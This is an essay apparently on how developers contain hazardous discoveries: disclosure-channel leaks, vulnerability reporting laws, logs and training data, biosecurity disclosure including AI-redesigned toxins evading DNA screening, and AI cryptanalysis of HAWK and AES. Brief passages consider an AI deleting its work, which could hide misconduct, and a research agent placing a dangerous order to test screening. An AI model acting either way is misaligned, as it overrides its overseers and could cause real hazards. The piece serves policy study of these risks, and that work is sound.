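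Better passwords don't stop theft by someone who is authorized to read the files. HackerOne checks reports of flaws from independent researchers for the affected companies, which pay rewards for good reports. Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain* describes an employee who joined in April 2022 and began offering other people's discoveries to HackerOne's customers under a false name. The employee contacted seven customers and collected a handful of rewards. On June 22, one customer became suspicious and complained. HackerOne's access logs showed that only one employee had opened all the reports in question, and the company moved to cut off that person's access within 24 hours.

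The log was useful only after the complaint, which the employee had provoked by asking for money. An employee who quietly sold the flaws to a spy agency might have kept doing so for years.

Through its Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft also tells security firms about flaws shortly before a patch comes out, so that the firms can protect their customers. The programme has about 100 partners, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). Most get 24 hours' notice, and a smaller vetted group gets up to two weeks. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPtech, for disclosing a major Windows flaw. Claims Journal (2025) reports that in 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking flaws in its Exchange email servers before a global hacking campaign.

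In the 2025 case, a researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft told MAPP partners about the flaw on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Attacks began on July 7, the day before Microsoft released the patch. The hackers eventually broke into more than 400 companies and government agencies, including the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal.

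Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro told Reuters that a leak from MAPP was the most likely explanation. Microsoft said there were "multiple working theories", and nobody has publicly proved a leak. Even if MAPP did leak, that may not explain most of the damage, because the July 8 patch was incomplete and attackers found a way around it later that month.

Microsoft tightened the programme anyway. Partners in countries that require them to report flaws to the government no longer receive code demonstrating a flaw. They get a general written description instead, and only when the patch comes out. They therefore lose their head start, and their customers get protection later.

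The most destructive leak came from the US National Security Agency, which had built hacking tools around flaws that it kept secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained some of these tools and began releasing them in 2016. How the group got them is still not publicly known. One of the tools exploited a flaw in Windows. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (Gaudion, 2024) describes how the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks used such a flaw in 2017 to cause serious harm around the world. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier, so most victims were people and organisations that hadn't installed it.

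We can't calculate a leak rate from these five cases. Channels that don't leak get no press coverage, which makes leaks look more common than they are. But some leaks also go unreported. Microsoft's leak stayed out of the press for more than four years, and a careful spy would leave little evidence.

### What each extra reader adds

The published accounts give a rough count of readers only for MAPP, and that is a count of companies. Still, the risk grows with the number of readers just as it does with the number of copies. If *n* readers each have an independent chance *p* of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

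1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table takes *p* to be 0.5%, an invented figure, and scales it down for shorter periods.

| Readers | Leak within 30 days | Leak within 90 days | Leak within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 18% |
| 200 | 8% | 22% | 63% |

How long a secret must be kept matters as much as how many people know it. Under these assumptions, sharing a secret with 200 people for 30 days is as risky as sharing it with five people for more than three years. A developer can therefore tell many defenders about a flaw just before the patch, but should keep the group small while the repair is still months away.

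MAPP offers a crude check on the 0.5% figure, and it suggests the figure isn't absurd. If 100 companies took part for 17 years and four of them leaked (one in 2012, two in 2021 and one in 2025), that would be 4 leaks in 1,700 company-years, or about 0.24% per company per year. This counts suspected leaks as real and leaves out any that nobody noticed, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

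The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because one stolen password can open a whole store, however few people are supposed to read it. If there is a 2% chance of this each year, on top of the risk from individual readers, the total yearly risk is 4.4% with five readers and 2.5% with one. Reducing the number of readers cannot bring it below 2%. Once few readers remain, the developer should focus on protecting the store, for example by requiring two-person access or keeping it off the main network.

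Readers may also leak for the same reason. The Wire China found 19 Chinese companies in MAPP, all subject to the same Chinese law on reporting flaws. If each leaked independently at a rate of 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be 9%. But if the law makes one company pass on what it learns, it probably makes the others do so too, and the risk from the first company is almost as large as the risk from all 19. When estimating this risk, a developer should count them as a single reader, the Chinese government, and ask what it would do with the information.

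### When the reader is a government

China's rules, which took effect in September 2021, require companies doing business in China to report flaws in products they make or use to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still gives the two-day limit. The rules also forbid researchers from publishing code that demonstrates a flaw, and generally prevent publication before a patch exists. In effect, the ministry learns of a flaw while attackers can still use it.

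According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the ministry must then share the reports with China's national emergency response team for computer networks. That team runs a database of flaws. The organisations the paper lists as having access include a contractor to the Chinese military and the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

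So there is good evidence of a route from companies to the intelligence service, but the evidence that its hackers use what arrives is more circumstantial. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the new rules were a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso point out that this rested on less than a year of data. Earlier, Moriuchi and Ladd (2017) studied a different database, which the service runs itself. In *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, they found signs that the service influenced what the database published. According to Cary and Del Rosso, that work indicated that the service probably passed serious flaws to its hackers and delayed publishing them.

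Public disclosure has also fallen in at least one area. From 2018 to 2020, the emergency team published a few hundred industrial control system flaws a year in its database, but it published only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that the system may help Chinese defenders, because security firms that can see the reports could learn to detect attacks before a patch exists. They couldn't confirm that the firms have this access.

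The rules may now apply to large numbers of AI findings. Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reports that the Chinese security company 360 says its AI agent has found close to 1,000 unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office. If the rules do apply, whatever an AI reports to its developer's staff would have to be reported to the state within two days. A foreign AI developer that shares a finding with a company in China faces the same problem, and a confidentiality agreement is unlikely to override the law.

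The European Union has a narrower rule. Since September 11, 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already using, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers have 24 hours from learning of the attacks to send an early warning through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026). They provide more detail later. National response teams normally share the reports with one another, but the European Commission says a team may delay sharing them on cybersecurity grounds in exceptional circumstances.

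Dozens of security experts opposed the duty in an open letter in October 2023, while the law was still a draft. They argued that the duty would give many government agencies access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which hackers would want to steal and governments might use for spying. They wanted the law to ban such use and to require reports only after a fix was available.

Their concern about a central target is reasonable, but the rule exposes much less than China's. It covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows, and the first notice needs little technical detail. If an AI finds a flaw and nobody has exploited it, the manufacturer doesn't have to report it under this rule.

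The United States doesn't generally make companies report the software flaws they find. Its agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the flaws they find or keep them secret. Under rules the White House published in November 2017, a board of agencies weighs a flaw's usefulness for spying and law enforcement against the danger to people who use the software.

WannaCry showed that the board also has to consider theft from the government. At RAND's rediscovery rate of about 0.06 a year, someone else has a 26% chance of finding a given flaw within five years. Adding a theft rate of 0.05 a year (an invented figure) raises the chance that the flaw is found or stolen to 42%. An agency that considers only rediscovery will therefore keep some flaws it ought to report. An AI developer deciding how long to hold a finding could make the same mistake.

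### Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse

The US government now also invites companies to send it reports of software flaws found with AI. Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, called for a clearinghouse to check such reports, remove duplicates and help distribute fixes. The White House launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages it with the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks.

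Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform run by the Carnegie Mellon University institute that houses CERT/CC, the centre that pioneered disclosure deadlines. Software sorts and ranks the reports, partly with AI, and passes them to CERT/CC, which may then contact the makers of the affected software. Validated information is also supposed to reach federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Participation is voluntary, and people who find vulnerabilities can still report them directly to the maintainers.

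According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official said at the launch that the clearinghouse was already taking in flaws while its administrators were still creating a way to share them without leaks. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't specified how it would protect sensitive data.

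Officials did emphasise legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share certain information about threats, and it provides for confidentiality. This protects the company that sends a report, but it doesn't stop a hacker from stealing the report. The legal protection was also uncertain, because the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The official told reporters that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

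Companies have reason to care about these details. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting flaws to Gold Eagle. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that unclear protections could make companies hesitate, particularly over flaws with no fix. Flaws with no fix are also the ones a thief would most want to steal from the store.

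Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for handling security flaws, worries about collecting so many of them in one place. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she asks why an attacker would hack a thousand organisations when one "bug jackpot" would do. She also points out that someone left CISA's own access keys for a cloud service in a public code repository for six months.

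A central store isn't necessarily worse than many small ones. If ten stores hold 100 flaws each and each store has a 2% yearly chance of a break-in, an average of 20 flaws will leak per year. One store of 1,000 flaws with the same 2% chance also leaks an average of 20. The large store can probably afford better defences than a volunteer project, but it also attracts better attackers, and a single break-in would give them every flaw. Gold Eagle may not replace the small stores, though. Maintainers need their own copies to write the fixes, so the central copy is usually an extra one.

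Delay would add to the risk. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size, and the outlet reported that submissions could wait weeks or months without more funding. Others doubted that Gold Eagle was needed. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security company Corridor, thought the private sector was already doing the job well and wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead.

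The critics do see possible benefits. Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse would be valuable if it checked reports before they reached maintainers and sent fixes to everyone affected. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

As of early September, Gold Eagle was still starting up. Wiley Rein was advising companies to check which protections applied to them before taking part, and to seek protection through contracts if the 2015 Act lapsed. The NSA, which collects flaws for spying, is part of the Pentagon, so a written promise to use the reports only for defence would probably reassure some companies.

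In November an intruder got into some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), another part of the Treasury. Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that FinCEN took some of its systems offline. The intrusion has no known link to Gold Eagle, whose intake platform is at Carnegie Mellon rather than the Treasury.

### Transcripts, alerts and training data

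An AI developer can restrict who reads a formal report of a hazardous discovery and still leave the same information in its transcripts and monitoring alerts. Suppose that five vetted people can read the report but 200 engineers can search the transcripts. If each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking the information in a given year, the yearly chance of a leak is 64%, compared with 63% if the developer had let the 200 engineers read the report. The restricted channel reduces the risk only if the developer also restricts access to the transcripts and alerts.

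AI companies have left logs exposed before. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats. Logs from agents that look for security flaws would be much more valuable to a thief than these ordinary ones.

Deleting transcripts early would reduce this risk, but investigators may need them to find out what an agent did. Access logs are safer to keep because they don't need to contain any exploit code, and they can still help investigators. HackerOne caught its employee with a log of who had opened which report. A developer can keep access logs for years, encrypt the dangerous parts of transcripts, and give the keys only to the few reviewers who need them. Deleting the keys later makes every encrypted copy unreadable,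 including the backups, but any decrypted copy that someone has kept stays readable.

Monitoring needs similar care. An alert can be a partial report with a link to the locked transcript. If an outside company supplies the monitoring model, the developer also has to treat that company's staff and logs as possible sources of leaks.

A secret that enters training data is harder to contain. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Some of these passages appeared in only one training document. A model won't memorise all its training data, but the developer can't restrict a public model's output to a small group of readers. If the developer discovers the problem later, it may have to withdraw or retrain the model.

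New data takes about six months to reach a public model. That delay gives little protection against flaws that stay unpatched for years, and none against a dangerous discovery that has no patch. The simplest precaution is to exclude all transcripts of flaw-hunting agents from training, though this may lose useful examples of skilled work. Filtering out only the dangerous passages would keep more data, but the filter would have to recognise every exploit, including those that neither the agent nor its monitor had flagged.

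## Can the danger be repaired once it is known? Software and pathogens compared

Coordinated disclosure and early publication are both based on the assumption that people who hear about a danger can help remove it, which is usually true of software but often false in biology. Unlike a software flaw that users have patched, a stolen recipe for a more contagious virus would stay valuable for as long as people remained vulnerable to that virus, which could be decades.

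### Who gains more from the knowledge

Publishing dangerous knowledge can help both attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) identifies factors that determine which side gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have learned the information anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain most if publication leads many more people to work on the problem, a good solution exists, and that solution can easily reach everyone who needs it.

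Software does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, because finding a bug is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. (This describes software at its best. Maintainers have a growing backlog of unfixed flaws, and replacing a widely used encryption method can take years.)

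Dangers in other fields can be harder to repair than software flaws. In 2003 a researcher with a computer security background published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Knowledge of nuclear technology favors attackers even more, since the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

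Some biological hazards are harder to repair than others. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. When they wrote, scientists had known about HIV for almost forty years and still had no vaccine. Covid-19 was a much easier target, but the first vaccine to succeed in a large trial still came about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Vaccinating half the world's population took roughly another year.

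The extra time changes the case for secrecy. Suppose that other people would find the same hazard at an average rate of *r* times a year, and that defenders working in secret would need five years to develop a countermeasure. Publication might speed up the work by bringing in more researchers. The last column of the table shows how quickly defenders would then have to finish for attackers to have the knowledge no longer, on average, than under secrecy.

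| Yearly rate | Found within 30 days | Found within 1 year | Found within 5 years | Publication must cut five years to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.5% | 6% | 26% | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 4% | 39% | 92% | 3 years 2 months |
| 2 | 15% | 86% | Over 99% | 4 years 6 months |

The lowest rate is RAND's estimate for software flaws, and the other two are illustrative. Nobody has measured the rate for biology. If that rate is low, secrecy will probably last until the countermeasure is ready, and publication would have to speed up the work enormously to be worthwhile. If it is high, secrecy will almost certainly fail and gains only about six months, so even a modest boost to vaccine research could justify publication.

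As with software, these calculations understate the danger of publication, because it informs every attacker at once. They also treat a day of exposure to a virus as equivalent to a day of exposure to a software bug, even though a company can often restore a hacked computer from a backup, while nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread.

Shevlane and Dafoe add that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. An AI that can coach people through laboratory work would widen this zone to include people who could not otherwise use a published method. Bengio and colleagues recorded that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that AI could give novices such help, so results judged safe to publish ten years ago may need to be reassessed.

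### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists have already argued very publicly about how much of a dangerous discovery to report. H5N1 bird flu seldom infects people but often kills those it infects. By February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The virus did not pass easily from person to person, but in 2011 two teams with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each reported making a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

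The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, what to do. In December the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, advice of a kind it had never given before. "The worst-case scenarios here are just enormous," its chair, Paul Keim, said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. A National Academies timeline notes that the recommendation was not binding.

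The board proposed a partial report for the public and a full one for selected scientists. In a statement carried by Bionity, Bruce Alberts, then editor of *Science*, agreed that many flu researchers, particularly those already working with related strains, had a "bona fide need to know" the details. Both journals were willing to consider cutting details from the papers, but only if the people who needed them could still get them.

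According to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), US officials began looking for a secure way to share the details of the H5N1 research with qualified people, but had not found one by late March 2012. American policy probably made their job harder. Under a 1985 presidential directive, basic research stays open unless the government classifies it. Classifying the details would have made them hard to share with flu laboratories in Asia, where many of the people watching for the virus worked.

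When the board met again in March, it had revised papers, a classified briefing on security and a reassuring clarification from one author that the airborne virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. Both appeared within three months. The new evidence contributed to this outcome, but so did the fact that the board's earlier compromise depended on a channel that didn't exist.

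How much the details helped defenders is unclear. Supporters of publication hoped that laboratories would look for the same genetic changes in wild viruses and get early warning of a pandemic. The Congressional Research Service reported doubts that surveillance was good enough for this, and concern that people watching for a short list of changes would miss others with the same effect. Kawaoka thought watching for dangerous traits was more important than watching for particular changes. If he was right, a report that described the trait but left out the changes might have given defenders much of the benefit.

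In its report that November, NSABB suggested that it may be appropriate to delay some findings until countermeasures have been developed, tested and made widely available. Like a software embargo, such a delay would end with a fix, but it would have no deadline. The board judged the countermeasures for H5N1 inadequate for a widespread emergency, so applying this rule strictly might have kept the two papers secret for years.

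### American rules since then

The US government has mostly responded by controlling which experiments it pays for. In 2012 it told its agencies to review the research they funded for possible misuse. In 2014 it paused funding for some *gain-of-function* research (experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous) on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in 2017 and began reviewing proposals for such research before funding them. In 2024 it announced a broader policy.

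On May 5, 2025, one day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready and ended funding for such work in countries such as China. The White House science office had 120 days to replace the 2024 policy and 90 days to revise a separate framework for companies that make DNA to order. Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, welcomed the order because it would make the genetic material for a deadly pathogen harder to buy. In October 2025, after the 90-day deadline, an industry representative said on a Microsoft podcast that the framework was still being rewritten. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, proposed in Congress, would strengthen the rules. Microsoft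 cited it in June 2026 as a sign of bipartisan support, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft urges stronger biosecurity safeguards as AI transforms biotechnology*.

Funding rules barely constrain an AI company that pays for its own research. If its model worked out a dangerous change to a biological virus by computation alone, there might be no grant to refuse and no laboratory protocol for a safety committee to review. The company's own staff would be the first people able to act, and they would depend on the model's report.

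### Stopping before the discovery is complete

Some people would prefer that an AI stop when it recognises a dangerous line of work and tell its overseers what kind of danger it met. The details would then remain undiscovered, so nobody could steal them.

The usual example comes from drug design. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described using a drug-discovery model to search for poisons. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). These included VX, a known nerve agent, and many unfamiliar molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules or publish the new structures. David Relman of Stanford University told the broadcaster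 that they had simply offered their result as a warning.

Without seeing the structures, other scientists learned that an ordinary drug-design tool could do this and roughly how fast, which was enough to start a debate about controls. But the 40,000 molecules were still stored on somebody's computer. At a steady pace, the model would have proposed the first hundred in under a minute. Stopping it automatically at that point would have supported almost the same warning and left 99.75% fewer molecules to protect.

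Stopping does less to limit what other people can do. Urbina and colleagues acknowledged that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again. In Bostrom's terms, stopping early removes most of the data hazard but leaves the idea hazard.

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that human researchers should not try to find out which viruses could cause a pandemic. Thousands of people already have the skills to make a virus from its published genome, so a credible announcement that a particular virus could spread through humanity would give all of them a potential weapon. Defenders would gain little by comparison, because they can't properly test a vaccine against a disease that nobody has caught yet. Esvelt wants an international ban on experiments to identify such viruses.

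Kevin Esvelt doesn't oppose openness in general. In 2014 he and his colleagues published the idea of using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to spread a genetic change through a wild population before anyone had tried it. He has defended that choice by arguing that such a change spreads slowly, is easy to detect and can be reversed. Shevlane and Dafoe apply much the same test.

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning enough to make a dangerous discovery. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (B. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) describes the example of Evo 2, an AI model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left viruses that infect human cells and similar hosts out of the training data, which made the model worse at predictions about human viruses, as intended. This presumably also made it less useful to people developing treatments for those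 viruses.

### What overseers lose when the AI stops

A rule that the AI must stop is easy to confuse with a rule that it must delete its work, which is much harder to defend. If the AI erases its work, investigators can't tell whether it had found something dangerous, misunderstood a harmless result or was hiding misconduct. They also lose the best evidence of what the model can do. A developer can avoid most of these problems by having the AI stop and lock the unfinished record so that only a few reviewers can open it. The developer then has to protect that record, but it contains less than a finished discovery would.

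Recognising the danger is difficult too. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft pointed out on the company's podcast that a person can look at a picture from an image generator and see that it is unacceptable, but can't do the same with a protein. The same design methods produce both medicines and toxins, so an AI that stops too readily would abandon much good research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system pursues 10,000 lines of work in a year, of which five are truly dangerous, and that it stops 90% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the rest. About 200 of its roughly 204 stops would be mistakes. Someone with the authority to let the work continue would have to review every stop.

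The choice also applies far more widely than one scientist's decision not to pursue an experiment. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A developer that trains its model to stop actually makes the decision for every copy, in all the laboratories that use the model.

The other main objection is that people can't prepare for a danger they have refused to examine. A doctor may not need to know the structure of a new nerve agent, because the standard treatments work to varying degrees against many nerve agents, but someone designing a detector probably does. Whether a short warning is enough therefore depends on what the defenders would do next.

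Esvelt proposes building defences that work even when the particular threat is unknown. He favours better protective masks, lamps that kill germs in indoor air, and routine genetic sequencing that would detect any new virus as it began to spread. This is persuasive for pandemics, because a list of possible viruses would always be incomplete. It is less so when the danger is a flaw in an existing safeguard, because the people who run the safeguard can fix the flaw only if someone tells them about it.

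### A hole in DNA screening, and its patch

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project found such a hole. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a toxin or a dangerous virus. The software mostly looks for similarity to known sequences. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Wittmann tested whether AI could rewrite a toxic protein so that it no longer resembled known sequences but would probably keep its shape.

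Researchers began with ricin, a well-known poison, and sent thousands of redesigned versions to two large DNA suppliers for testing. Up to 100% got past the screening, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. A White House biosecurity official called it the field's first "zero day", a computer security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

Horvitz asked Microsoft's security staff how they handled zero days and copied their approach. The team told the makers of the screening software privately, and Wittmann recalled that the first fix was in place on the major platforms within a week or two. To test whether the fix worked for more than ricin, the team then generated about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins). Around July 2024, the team alerted suppliers worldwide through an industry group with more than 40 members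 and pointed them to the updated software. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

Even after the patches, the software missed about 3% of the variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. It isn't clear how dangerous those variants were, because the team worked only on computers and never made the proteins. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Michigan Public that laboratory tests would be an important check but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid them. So defenders sometimes have to repair a biological flaw without knowing whether anyone could have exploited it.

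The episode is strong evidence against a blanket rule that an AI should stop and report only the kind of danger it has found. A warning that "AI can disguise toxins" would have alerted the suppliers without giving them anything to test their software on. The patch fixed only software, though, and did not make people less vulnerable to ricin. The project shows that some safeguards in biology, such as the checks on who can buy DNA, can be repaired, and an AI that finds a weakness in one of them can treat it much like any other bug.

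Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave four patched programs a harder test. Two handled it without further changes, and newer versions of the others improved. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins also suggested that current AI tools have difficulty disguising a protein as thoroughly as in that test while keeping it working. But the repair may not last, because better design tools could defeat any screen that relies on similarity, and nobody yet has a replacement ready for use. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the two suppliers, wanted the original test repeated every six months.

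### Sharing the sensitive data

The team then had to decide how much to publish, a question that flu researchers and officials had failed to resolve in 2012. Some experts it consulted wanted everything published so that others could build on the work, and some wanted to withhold anything an attacker could use. Reviewers for *Science* asked for some of the missing details.

Applicants can request the sensitive material from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation that holds it in three tiers. The first contains the redesigned sequences, the second adds which of them the screening software caught, and the third contains the code. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants give their identity, employer and purpose, a committee of experts reviews the request, and those it approves sign agreements that include confidentiality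 terms. Applicants who are turned down get the reasons and can reply.

The second tier is more sensitive than the first. Suppose someone ordered redesigned toxins at random, and each had a 3% chance of getting past the software. On average, they would set off the alarm about 32 times before one got through, and suppliers check customers as well as orders. Someone with the list of missed designs could order one of those first, without setting off the alarm.

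The team decided what to restrict by asking how much publication would add to what an attacker could already do. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Jacob Beal, who worked on the patches, saw no point in withholding the finding from people who were already close to making it themselves. By that reasoning, the team could safely talk to people who could have repeated the experiment within a few hours. The final paper also disclosed more than a first version from December 2024.

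A permanent archive gives leaks more time to happen. If each of 40 approved readers had a 0.5% chance of leaking material each year (an invented rate), the chance of at least one leak over ten years would be 87%. Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, so IBBIS will need to use its ability to release material that is no longer dangerous wherever it can.

Wittmann said it took between a year and a half and nearly two years to decide what to publish and how, compared with a week or two for the first patch. Later teams should be faster because they can use the same arrangement, as the 2026 study already does.

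Biology still lacks a general place to report such findings. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, proposed basic rules for people who find flaws in DNA screening. They should not publish a flaw without a patch, set an impossible deadline, demand a reward, test a company's system without its consent, or create a real hazard. An AI research agent that can order supplies could break the last two rules at once by placing a dangerous order to see whether it went through. Millett also called for a reliable reporting system, which would have to reach many more kinds of people than a report to a software maintainer does. As Trump and colleagues note, the relevant experts are scattered across hospitals, universities, DNA suppliers and public health agencies.

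They also doubt that a fixed embargo makes sense in biology. The White House order of June 2026 lets AI developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, which they consider useful for software but too short for biological risks. They would instead lift the restriction once defenders had finished a specific job, such as updating the screening software or validating a diagnostic test, and independent auditors had confirmed it. That would suit a finding like Microsoft's. For a virus with no vaccine in prospect, there may be no such job to finish, and the auditors would have to keep reviewing whether the finding should stay secret.

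## What the existence of a secret gives away: AI attacks on cryptography in 2026

Even when overseers keep the details of a discovery secret, other people may work out that it exists. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked through British and American journals in a university library. Two years earlier he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes undergo fission, or split, without outside help, and he wanted to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response. The journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and the leading researchers seemed to have dropped the subject. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

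Flyorov was right. American physicists had been holding back their papers on fission since 1940, which kept the results from Germany but left a gap that a specialist could notice. The letter's influence is hard to judge because Soviet spies had been sending reports on the British bomb project since 1941, but Flyorov reached his conclusion without them. He learned that well-informed people thought a bomb was worth attempting, but nothing about how to build one. Bostrom calls this kind of information an idea hazard.

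In 2026 AI companies had a similar problem with attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it.

### Attacks on codes that nobody was using

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could forge most of the signatures in use today, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new signature schemes that would resist quantum attacks. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, found a faster way to recover its secret keys.

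HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but they didn't know whether anyone could find it until Mythos did. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), this cut the expected number of operations needed to break HAWK-256, the small version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. With about 67 million times fewer operations, a job that would have taken a computer 7,700 years would take an hour. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the person guiding it was not an expert on lattices.

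The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack. Its designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but that would have removed much of the reason for choosing HAWK. They withdrew it from the competition on July 29, the day after Anthropic published the attack (Saarinen, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, 2026).

Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data by repeating a step, called a round, ten times in the version that Mythos studied. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. The best attacks on seven rounds build an enormous table of intermediate results and search it. At one stage the attacker had to try 256 possible values, but Mythos found a way to search the table without knowing which value was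 correct. Together with some further changes, this made the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

The attack on AES reduced to seven rounds still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. Neither result put any deployed system at risk, because nobody was using HAWK and real systems use all the rounds of AES.

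Anthropic told HAWK's designers about their scheme's weakness in June. It also asked academics to check its findings, and gave copies to the US government and industry partners before publishing on July 28. Mythos had found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month of checking to become confident that it was correct.

The company left open what researchers should do if a model found "vulnerabilities in cryptosystems where attacks do have an immediate real-world impact". It thought academia, government and industry would all have to help answer that question.

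### November 16 to November 30

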